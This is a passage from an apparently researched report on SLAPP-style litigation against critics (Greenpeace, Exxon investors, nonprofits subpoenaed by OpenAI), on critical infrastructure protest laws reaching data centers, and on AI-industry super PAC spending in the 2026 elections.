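In February 2025, just before the trial, Greenpeace International sued Energy Transfer in Amsterdam. It asked the court to declare that both American lawsuits were abusive and to make the company pay for the harm they had caused. It relied on Dutch law and on an EU directive against SLAPPs that came into force in May 2024.

Two parts of the directive could help a European group that loses a case abroad. Article 16 lets a court in an EU country refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if it finds the foreign case "manifestly unfounded or abusive". Article 17 lets the target of an abusive foreign case sue at home for its costs and losses. If courts apply these rules, a Dutch court could order a company that won in North Dakota to compensate the group it sued.

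Energy Transfer asked American courts to stop the Dutch case. Gion declined in September 2025, but the North Dakota Supreme Court overruled him in May 2026. Justice Jerod Tufte wrote that Greenpeace's claims were "a collateral attack on the jury's verdict", according to E&E News' *North Dakota court hinders Greenpeace Dakota Access countersuit*. Chief Justice Lisa Fair McEvers dissented, citing testimony from an expert in Dutch law that a Greenpeace victory in Amsterdam would not necessarily undermine the verdict, according to ICT, an Indigenous news outlet.

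Gion's August order follows the majority's narrower instructions. Greenpeace International must withdraw any claim that the North Dakota case had no legal foundation, and may not seek money that would offset the verdict. It may still sue over the dismissed federal case and over statements the company made outside court. The Transnational Litigation Blog argues that this is even more intrusive than a complete ban, because American judges are choosing which questions the Dutch court may consider. The North Dakota court's worry is understandable, though, because a losing defendant normally appeals, and a separate suit abroad to recover the damages would make the verdict meaningless.

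On June 3, the Dutch judges ruled that they could hear the case, but not under the directive, because Energy Transfer filed its lawsuits in 2017 and 2019, before the directive existed. They took jurisdiction under ordinary Dutch law because the group ran its defense from Amsterdam and had its main interests there. They have not yet decided whether either American case was abusive.

Legal scholars van Houtert and Pasqua (2026) dispute the court's ruling on the directive in *Dutch Court Establishes Jurisdiction in the Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Case*. They point out that the directive has no clause excluding older cases, and that a SLAPP does its harm through years of pressure. The court's reasoning could also weaken the directive's Article 16, which Greenpeace International might need if Energy Transfer tries to collect its $64.4 million in the Netherlands.

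### ExxonMobil and its shareholders

In January 2024 ExxonMobil sued two of its investors, Arjuna Capital in Massachusetts and Follow This in the Netherlands. They had filed a shareholder proposal asking the company to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster, including those from burning its products. A company that wants to keep a proposal off the ballot usually asks the staff of the markets regulator, the SEC, whether they would object. Exxon instead asked a federal judge in Texas to rule that it could leave the proposal out. It also sought its legal costs, but not damages.

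Exxon had a reasonable legal argument. Under SEC rules, a company could exclude a proposal that shareholders had already voted on twice in five years if support in the latest vote was below 15 percent. A similar proposal had received about 10.5 percent in 2023.

The investors withdrew the proposal within two weeks, which would normally have ended the matter, but Exxon continued its lawsuit, arguing that they would file another. In May the judge dropped Follow This from the case because a Texas court had no authority over it, but let the claim against Arjuna continue. Arjuna then promised never again to submit a climate proposal to Exxon, and in June the judge dismissed the case because nothing remained to decide.

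Exxon therefore got more from Arjuna than it had asked the court for, since the ruling it sought would have covered only one proposal. The suit irritated other shareholders. CalPERS, the California pension fund, voted against all of Exxon's directors in protest, but the directors easily won reelection.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left after a struggle for control, and later started a rival company. In 2024 he sued over OpenAI's plan to convert from a nonprofit into a more conventional business. OpenAI (2025) countersued, accusing Musk of making it "his project to take down OpenAI". OpenAI's lawyers then looked for evidence that Musk was backing other opponents of the restructuring.

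Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that at least seven nonprofits revealed that they had received subpoenas:

- The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies;
- Encode, which works on AI policy;
- the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that makes grants;
- Ekō, a campaign group;
- the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI;
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology;
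- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder and only employee, received one subpoena for the organization and another for himself in August 2025. The subpoenas covered every source of funding, with dates and amounts, and all documents about OpenAI's structure and governance, which would have included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston said he did not mind being asked whether Musk funded the group, but that it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, so Musk would have had to be "very thrifty about it".

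Encode, which had three staff, also received two subpoenas, one addressed to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law, and OpenAI asked for all its documents and communications about the bill or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said Encode had no funding from Musk and no communications with him. The request to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly covered two other California bills, including one that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

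OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had involved itself in Musk's case by filing a brief against the restructuring. He said the company subpoenaed the others because they too seemed to oppose the restructuring and might have had Musk's backing. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he also said that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin and that having a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena is standard procedure. Kwon said OpenAI had only offered comments on SB 53 and had not opposed it, but Field says the company publicly fought the bill.

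The subpoenas did some damage even where the recipients resisted them. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterward, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

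The judge had allowed OpenAI to gather evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company, but said in August 2025 that she was reconsidering after "having seen the scope of the discovery". Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to produce everything, and by October he had not done so. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

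In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's case to trial. OpenAI called his suit baseless and part of a "pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. A magistrate judge in a group of copyright lawsuits has since ordered OpenAI to hand over transcripts of testimony from the Musk case, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*.

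### How the cases differ

| Case | Legal basis | Sum at stake | Critic's relation to the dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris and ABC | Libel | $10 billion claimed | Broadcast the accusation | ABC apologized and paid legal fees, but no damages |
| R.J. Reynolds and Fischer | Subpoena | No damages claimed | Outside researcher | Fischer gave up his data without the children's names |
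| Energy Transfer and Greenpeace | Defamation, conspiracy, trespass and other claims | $345 million after the reduction | Campaigned against the pipeline; its role in the protests is disputed | The company won at trial; appeals are ahead |
| ExxonMobil and two investors | SEC rules on shareholder proposals | Legal costs only | Filed the proposal | The investors withdrew it, and Arjuna promised to file no more |
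| OpenAI and seven nonprofits | Subpoenas | No damages claimed | Outsiders, though Encode had filed a brief | The Midas Project had avoided full disclosure by October 2025 |

Only Energy Transfer has won a verdict. ABC and the investors Exxon sued gave in before any court decided whether they had done anything wrong. The sums involved do not explain why, since Exxon asked for no damages and still obtained a lasting promise not to submit climate proposals. OpenAI's subpoenas helped the company less, because they turned a little-known dispute about its corporate structure into a story about intimidation.

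Anti-SLAPP laws would have been most useful in the two defamation cases, but a judge might still have let those claims proceed, since ABC had made an error and Energy Transfer could produce some evidence. California's law, one of the strongest, was little help to Encode and The Midas Project because OpenAI was not suing them.

### When the company has a real grievance

The companies reply that they are the injured party. Energy Transfer's chief executive said that protesters burned the company's equipment and tried to cut holes in its pipeline, and that the protests delayed the project by about 90 days. A company should be able to recover such losses from whoever caused them, and to sue over a damaging lie, including one told to its bank. If campaigners could never be liable for what they said, banks would have less reason to believe them.

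Deciding who did what is difficult. In a 1982 case about a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi, in which some supporters had used violence, the Supreme Court held that the organizers did not have to compensate the shops for business lost through peaceful persuasion. It also held that belonging to a group does not make someone liable for other members' violence. By that standard, Energy Transfer needs separate evidence against each Greenpeace organization. The Dutch judges similarly told the company to specify which of the three had committed each act.

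An appeal court may still uphold the defamation findings against Greenpeace International, but only if it accepts that the group was responsible for particular false statements and knew, or strongly suspected, that they were false. Asking a bank to stop lending is lawful in itself. The same distinction applies to critics of AI companies. An advocate who tells an investor that building superintelligence is too dangerous is stating an opinion, but one who says that a named company faked its safety tests should be able to prove it.

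Hidden coordination can also be wrong. The tobacco industry secretly paid for smokers' groups that claimed to be independent, and outsiders learned how the groups worked largely because litigation forced the companies to release their files. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary appealed to a similar principle, saying that the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". Suspicion about Musk's funding was plausible in at least one case, since he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015.

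But OpenAI could have answered that question with a narrower request, by asking each group whether it had received money or instructions from Musk or a competitor. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. A list of every donor, or messages about a state safety bill, would reveal far more than any ties to Musk and would be useful to a company that expects to face the same groups over the next bill.

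## Critical infrastructure protest laws and data centers

Energy Transfer responded to the Standing Rock protests with lawsuits, and state legislators responded by raising the penalties for anyone who tried the same tactics again. Oklahoma enacted a critical infrastructure law in May 2017, and its sponsor told a House committee that the Dakota Access protests had prompted it. Legislators in other states copied the idea, mostly to protect oil and gas, but some of their wording is broad enough to cover data centers, which residents across the country are now trying to keep out.

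### How the laws work

Oklahoma's law lists protected sites ranging from refineries to telephone poles, raises the penalties for trespassing on them, and fines organizations that help. Many later laws share these three parts.

In Oklahoma, entering a pipeline site without permission is a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both. Entering with intent to disrupt the site's operations is a felony, punishable by a year in prison, a fine of at least $10,000, or both. Vandalizing equipment can lead to ten years in prison. An organization that conspires with the offenders can owe up to $1 million.

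Under Florida's law, entering posted infrastructure property can bring a five-year sentence, even if the trespasser damages nothing. Trespass on private property there usually carries at most 60 days in jail.

ALEC based a model bill, the Critical Infrastructure Protection Act, on Oklahoma's law, according to Bolts' *A Weapon by the State to Silence Our Voices*. In December 2017 ALEC wrote to legislators asking them to support the model. The next day Frank Hoagland, an Ohio state senator and ALEC member, asked his colleagues to co-sponsor a bill. He acknowledged that Ohio had not seen protests on the scale of those in other states, but said "it makes sense to be prepared".

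Emails obtained by The Guardian show that oil and gas lobbyists were closely involved in critical infrastructure protest legislation in several states. In January 2020, a lobbyist for two industry trade groups sent a draft bill to the chief counsel of West Virginia's legislative energy committee. State legislator John Kelly introduced a bill that month and told a constituent that the natural gas industry had requested it "because protesters entered a drilling site and destroyed equipment".

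ALEC's spokesman, Lars Dalseide, said the model applied only to people who break into or damage a facility, and that he believed such acts "were already against the law before 2017". That helps ALEC answer the charge that it wants to ban protest, but raises the question of why states needed new laws. The best answer is that damage to a working gas pipeline can endanger far more people than damage to a shop, though this is a weaker reason for harsh penalties at a construction site where no gas is flowing yet.

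As of October 2025, the *US Protest Law Tracker* from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) listed infrastructure bills in 28 states and enacted laws in 21. Two of the 21, Oregon and Utah, had narrowed their bills considerably before passing them, which leaves 19 with laws that more clearly threaten peaceful protesters. According to ICNL's Elly Page, at least 17 states had enacted such laws by September 2022 (Page (2022), in *Protecting Americans’ Right to Peaceful Assembly*). Greenpeace USA counts 23 states. The counts differ partly because sources define these laws differently. The Guardian, for example, includes a 2023 Georgia law on damaging infrastructure that is missing from the tracker's infrastructure list.

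### Charges and court challenges

The Guardian reports scores of criminal and civil charges under these laws. In Texas, prosecutors charged 31 activists after a protest in which people rappelled off a bridge to hang banners against oil and gas. West Virginia prosecutors charged eight people, six of them senior citizens, over protests against the Mountain Valley Pipeline. In Louisiana, three activists and a journalist faced charges.

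Much less is known about convictions. A felony charge can deter people even if it doesn't lead to a conviction, because few want to risk years in prison. Rico Sisney, one of those charged in Texas, said he now approaches protests with "a great deal of caution".

Prosecutors can also bring felony charges without a special law. Minnesota had repeatedly considered critical infrastructure bills but had not enacted any by October 2025. Its governor vetoed one in 2018. Prosecutors there still charged opponents of the Line 3 oil pipeline with felony theft, and at least 66 of those charges were open when Floodlight's *‘They criminalize us’* appeared.

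Constitutional challenges are difficult where a protester has entered fenced private land, because freedom of speech does not include a right to trespass. But Ruddock, in *Coming Down the Pipeline*, notes that the laws also make protests on public land riskier. Some of the laws do not require a fence or a sign. West Virginia dropped that requirement in 2024, so people there may find it harder to know when they have entered a protected site.

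In 2019 South Dakota passed a related law that made people and organizations liable for "riot boosting", which could include advising or encouraging protesters who then used force. After a constitutional challenge, the state agreed that October not to enforce many of the provisions that could apply to peaceful protesters and their supporters. Five months later it enacted a more typical infrastructure law, with fines for organizations that conspire with trespassers.

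### Three ways a law can cover a data center

A legislature can name data centers, protect telecommunications facilities in words that might include them, or add a general clause for similar sites.

Oregon's definition of critical infrastructure includes "a data center", according to the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2851* (2025). Those words were already law, since the bill would have replaced only the definition's phrase about fiber optic cables. The definition applies to the crime of domestic terrorism, not to trespass. The law punishes people who destroy or substantially damage infrastructure, or try to, in order to disrupt its services, so it does not cover someone who only sits down in a data center's driveway.

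A Kansas bill might cover data centers as telecommunications infrastructure. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2061* (2025), as amended by a House committee, covers any facility "used for wireline, broadband or wireless telecommunications or video services infrastructure". Its examples include backup power supplies and "equipment buildings". A prosecutor could argue that a data center is a large equipment building full of broadband connections. A defense lawyer could reply that the other examples, such as cables, antennas and cabinets, are things a phone or cable company uses to carry other people's data. The bill's origin supports the defense, because a lobbyist requested it for Charter Communications, a cable company. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger for a building where internet networks connect to one another than for one used to train AI models.

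The Montana Legislature's *HB 257* (2025) added "broadband, and wired communications infrastructure" to the state's critical infrastructure law, with poles, lines and attached equipment as examples. That probably covers the cables leading into a data center but not the building. The law also defines critical infrastructure broadly as systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would be debilitating. This definition does not extend the law's penalties to data centers, because the penalties apply to a "critical infrastructure facility", which has a separate list.

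Indiana's 2019 law has the general clause most useful to a prosecutor. The law lists electric, water, telecommunications and other facilities, then adds any "facility that is substantially similar" to one of them. A data center resembles a telecommunications facility in some ways, but a defendant could object that nobody could have known in advance that the law covered data centers. Courts are supposed to be especially strict about vague wording when a law carries prison time.

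| Law or bill | How it might cover a data center | Penalty for entering without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Names data centers | None under this law |
| Kansas | Telecommunications wording | Up to a year in jail, or about two years in prison if the person meant to impede operations |
| Montana | Telecommunications wording, probably only for cables and network equipment | Up to 18 months if the person meant to impede operations |
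| Indiana | "Substantially similar" facilities | Up to 30 months |

These laws may cover more data centers because of their power equipment than because of any of this wording. The Kansas law protects fenced or posted property that contains a listed facility, and its list includes substations and power plants. A fenced data center with its own substation would therefore seem to qualify, however "equipment buildings" is interpreted.

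That could become more common because states are pressing data centers to supply their own electricity. An August 2026 order in Pennsylvania requires them to pay for their own energy infrastructure, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), and Tech Policy Press (2026) describes bills that would require them to supply some of their own power. Residents who demand such rules to protect their electricity bills may make it riskier to protest at the site.

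Protests against the power lines that serve data centers carry even greater legal risk in some states. In North Carolina, deliberately obstructing an energy facility, including one under construction, can bring more than 15 years in prison and a mandatory $250,000 fine.

### ALEC's 2026 draft

ALEC's *Critical Infrastructure Security Act* would remove most of the doubt. It lists data centers alongside communications networks and internet exchange points, and lets a state agency add other kinds of facility by rule.

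Entering a restricted area without authority would be a misdemeanor. It would become a felony if the person:

- meant to steal, damage, sabotage, study nonpublic security measures or commit another felony;
- carried a weapon or a tool adapted for disabling infrastructure;
- injured someone, substantially interrupted an essential service or caused losses above a set amount;
- had a previous conviction under the act.

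The draft leaves the amount blank, along with the grades of most offenses. A blockade that stopped work at a data center for even a day could be very expensive, so if a state chose a low amount, a peaceful sit-in inside the fence could easily become a felony.

The draft is milder than the Oklahoma law in one respect, because intent to disrupt operations does not by itself make entry a felony. But a separate sabotage offense covers people who interfere with "security operations" to obstruct a facility. This might include protesters who chain themselves to equipment and make guards cut them loose. Defacing property, which could include painting a slogan, would also be a felony.

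The draft's protections for protest are weaker than its summary suggests. Its findings state that peaceful advocacy and journalism should not be crimes "merely because they occur near critical infrastructure", but findings explain a law's purpose and do not normally give a defendant a separate defense. The title includes the word "exceptions", but no section contains a general exception for protest. The draft also looks unfinished, because one clause refers to a Section 14 and the bill ends at Section 12.

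Three clauses would give protesters and their supporters some real protection. Protest or civil disobedience could not establish terrorist intent without proof of a specific aim to intimidate or coerce. People who provided lawyers, medical help, lodging or transportation would not be liable unless they knew that this support would assist a crime. An organization would be liable only if its agent committed the offense on its behalf, or if a senior manager approved or "recklessly tolerated" it. Unlike Oklahoma's law, the draft has no special fines for organizations.

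Parts of ALEC's draft closely follow Louisiana law. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 804 (HB 429)* (2026) extended the crime of unauthorized entry to drones and hacking, and the draft covers both. The act set a prison term of five to 20 years for entry or theft with terrorist intent, and the draft suggests the same range. For ordinary theft, the draft copies the penalties Louisiana had before the act, including a lower tier for property worth less than $25,000. The act abolished that tier. Someone probably worked from both the old statute and the new bill, though the similarities do not show who.

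The data center provision in ALEC's draft does not seem to have come from Louisiana's act. The state's official digest lists drilling operations and public drinking water systems as the act's additions to the protected list, and does not mention data centers. ALEC's draft also lacks the exemption in Louisiana's 2018 law for lawful assembly and for peaceful and orderly picketing and demonstrations.

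In June 2026, ALEC's text was still a legislator's proposal, awaiting debate and a vote. It is unclear whether ALEC has adopted it since.

### How opponents have stopped data centers

Opponents of data centers have been able to stop many projects before officials approved them, whereas pipeline protesters often turned to blockades after approval. According to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026), 833 groups in 49 states were opposing data centers. In the first three months of 2026 they blocked or delayed 75 projects, as many as in all of 2025.

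The category "blocked or delayed" combines canceled projects with those that lost a few months, and opposition is not always the only cause. After residents petitioned and protested over water use, air quality and costs, one developer dropped a 250-megawatt data center and blamed zoning changes (Fortune, 2026).

Local bans are better evidence of the opponents' strength because they require an official decision. By August 2026, more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). In Monterey Park, California, 88 percent of voters sided with the opponents. In the November 2026 elections, opponents reportedly won 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers.

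New York was the first state to adopt a moratorium on very large data centers. The measure pauses state permits for facilities above a certain size for up to a year while officials write standards for their location, energy use and environmental effects. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, saw the measure's passage in June as a sign that the movement was winning in both Republican and Democratic areas. Events in Texas support that view, since in August Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centers until regulators had finished an audit.

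These decisions are a form of exclusion, since a community or state refuses to host an industry. The voters' motives differ from those of people who consider advanced AI too dangerous to build. Most reported complaints are about water, noise, land and electricity bills, and a company can answer some of them by paying more or building elsewhere. But a company that needs a site faces the same obstacle whatever the voters' reasons.

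Critical infrastructure laws increase the penalties for trespass, so they can do little to stop data center opponents who are winning through zoning rules, permits and elections. The laws would matter more if a state overrode local bans and residents who could no longer stop data centers by voting turned to blockades.

### Arrests under ordinary laws

Police arrested at least 37 people for protesting against data centers between January and early August 2026, according to a count by the technology news site Futurism, reported in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026). Most of those arrested had been peaceful and had broken what Morales calls "petty rules".

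Many of the arrests took place at public meetings. In February, police in Claremore, Oklahoma, arrested Darren Blanchard, a farmer who had spoken slightly past his three-minute limit. The city charged him with criminal trespass, which carries a $200 penalty, according to 404 Media's *Bodycam Shows Moment Cops Arrested a Man for Speaking Too Long*. In July, police in Emporia, Kansas, arrested a high school physics teacher for clapping at a city meeting, according to 404 Media's *Person Opposing Data Center Arrested for Clapping at City Meeting*. Oklahoma and Kansas both have critical infrastructure laws, but neither arrest took place at a pipeline or a data center.

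Protesters can also face serious charges under ordinary criminal law. At a University of Michigan event about a planned data center, police arrested protesters for breaking and entering and felony larceny, according to the activists' newsletter stopthedatacenter. Prosecutors later dropped those charges, and the county's chief prosecutor said publicly that they should not have been brought. Seven local activists have since faced disorderly conduct charges.

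The police have also been watching what opponents write. In December 2025 an intelligence center inside the Philadelphia Police Department warned other agencies that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centers. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The center cited a post about wanting to "burn down" data centers, but also references to the science fiction novel *Dune*. It treated "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a warning sign while acknowledging "a lack of specific information on plans" for an attack in the area.

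Such a bulletin can affect protesters even if no one is charged, because an officer who has read it may arrive at a zoning hearing expecting extremists.

### Threats and violence

Some of the danger is real. In April 2026 someone fired at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Moneywise reported that nobody was hurt and that the FBI opened an investigation. Heatmap News found that some of the most popular online replies to the news approved of the attack.

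Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* (2026) reports two other cases. An Indiana councilwoman said that while she was at a meeting about a data center, someone "swatted" her family by making a false emergency call to send armed police to her home. In Illinois, police arrested a man accused of threatening to shoot city officials or contractors over a data center proposal.

The Miami Herald reports that researchers at the Soufan Center, which studies political violence, have seen online threats rise since early 2024 and say the threats increasingly name the officials who approve projects. A study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center also found that hostility was shifting from executives to local officials.

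Supporters of stronger infrastructure laws have cited violence by unknown attackers to argue for them before. After shootings at electrical substations in several states in December 2022, ALEC promoted its earlier model bill as a solution. Utah soon considered a bill that, as introduced, could have covered peaceful protests, although there was no evidence that climate activists were behind the attacks.

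Attacks on officials are a poor argument for laws about trespassing at data centers. Gibson's house is not critical infrastructure, and shooting at it was already a serious crime. Threats are also already illegal. In California's Imperial County, where residents are fighting a large data center, prosecutors said they expected to charge a man with making criminal threats, a felony (KPBS, 2026).

In November 2026, Dutch police arrested hundreds of people after a protest at a Microsoft data center turned violent, and seized break-in tools and items they suspected were stolen from the construction site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. A similar event in the United States, or sabotage or a mass break-in at a data center, would give legislators a better argument for adding data centers to their lists of critical infrastructure,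 and ALEC's draft already contains the wording to do so.

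## The AI industry's political campaign compared with tobacco and oil

In August 2025 a group of technology investors and the president of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in backing. It wanted Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national standard, much as tobacco companies had wanted states to override local smoking bans. Unlike the tobacco companies, whose opponents had little money, Leading the Future faced well-funded opponents, largely because Anthropic, another frontier AI company, helped fund them.

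### Leading the Future

Most of the money came from four people. According to the news site NOTUS, the super PAC reported raising $50.3 million in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million, as did Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI is not among the main donors that NOTUS lists.

By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates had together announced raising over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The affiliates include Think Big, which supports Democrats; American Mission, which supports Republicans; and Build American AI, a nonprofit advocacy group.

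The nonprofit can keep its donors secret, whereas a super PAC must report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The nonprofit can still run ads that praise or criticize a candidate's record on AI, as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". The network's spending can also be hard to trace. The Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

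The model for this kind of committee is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an industry using this method builds up a huge fund, attacks candidates who want to regulate it and supports allies in both parties. Fairshake took credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. It also gave small sums to candidates who were almost certain to win, which rewarded friends and improved its record of backing winners.

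Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, but most of those wins were expected. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

Leading the Future's advertisements do not always mention AI. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, American Mission ran an advertisement promoting Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress, as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The closest it came to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China", the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, has collected more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs on various sides, and its researchers say most do not discuss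 AI, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The campaign for Proposition 188 also avoided its sponsors' real subject, but it misdescribed the measure too. The claims about Gober's loyalty to Trump may be accurate, but they do not explain to voters why an AI super PAC paid for the advertisement.

### Public First and Meta's committees

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, which wants stronger rules for AI companies. It too has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PACs.

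Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. But in the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Both can be true if that money came from other donors, but a restricted gift that pays for a group's policy work can still free other donations for candidates.

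Meta has put its money mainly into state politics. Its super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on candidates friendly to AI in states including California, Illinois and Texas. It also joined Google in creating California Leads, a $10 million committee for California's legislative races.

The networks sometimes support the same candidate. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, the Republican frontrunner for governor of Florida. Public First also ran advertisements for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. Overriding those laws is Leading the Future's main goal, so at least one network had probably misjudged him or was backing a likely winner to gain access later.

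### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first major target. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for developers of the most advanced AI models and became law in December 2025. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, so the June primary would effectively decide the election.

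Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Published figures for spending by his AI supporters are all higher, but they range from $13 million to nearly $19 million because they cover different groups. Jobs and Democracy alone spent $13 million, and three AI-focused super PACs together spent nearly $19 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) attributes about $15 million to Public First.

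Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in help from former New York City mayor Michael Bloomberg (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*), which makes it hard to credit Leading the Future with the result.

The result did little for its cause anyway. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On election night he told the two AI companies he associated with the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

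The attack may still have served as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". A legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that it could bring $8 million in hostile advertising, but also that Bores became nationally famous and attracted even more money in his support. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin favors regulation, so he has reason to see the attack as a failure, but it was a weak deterrent if it raised Bores's profile.

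Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his race for the state Senate after criticizing AI super PAC money. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election spending seem to conflict, partly because they come from different dates and cover different sets of committees. The lowest figure below is from a KERA News (2026) article first published in June and updated in August. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a tracker run by the news site Transformer.

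| Count | Published | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets, in KERA News | June, updated in August | $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs in congressional races |
| Transformer, in Rogelberg | June 26 | More than $50 million | AI-related super PACs |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Jenkins | August 16 | $55.5 million | Federal races |
| FEC records, in Sledge | October 29 | $50.7 million | Primaries only; the two main networks |
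| Tech Influence Watch, in Sataua | November 4 | $79 million | 68 House and Senate seats |
| Transformer, in Gage | November 6 | $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs' spending for or against candidates |

The last two totals date from nearly the same time, so they probably differ because the trackers count different groups. The $250 million figure in election headlines adds AI spending to crypto spending, which was about $170 million.

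These totals do not measure what the groups raised. Leading the Future's network announced more than $140 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, but Gage reports that all the super PACs on the network's side spent only $27.9 million on candidates. Some of the rest went to nonprofit advocacy, state races and running costs, and the announced total may include unpaid pledges.

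Gage puts spending by super PACs that want stricter rules at $44.4 million. These groups spent about 60 percent more on federal candidates than the industry's allies did, although the allies had raised more money.

### What the November results can show

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers, spent about $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts AI spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, and Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records.

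The network also backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, though it spent its North Carolina money on the primary. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

But Republicans lost almost everywhere. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Republicans who lost with the AI industry's financial backing might therefore have lost anyway.

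Public First backed candidates in both parties, so its results help separate the effect of party from that of AI policy. Among the candidates it supported, Gage lists four Democrats who won and four Republicans who lost. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was its one Republican success. If support for AI regulation had decided these races, the Republicans it backed should have done better.

A House race in Florida supports the same conclusion. Leading the Future's Democratic arm supported Jared Moskowitz, while Public First's Republican arm spent more than three times as much on his opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, so the industry's side succeeded with a Democratic candidate.

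Two newer super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, claimed perfect records. All 11 of their targets lost, counting one Ohio senator twice. All the targets were Republicans except Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. His defeat is hard to attribute to the national swing, but one race is not enough to show that the spending worked.

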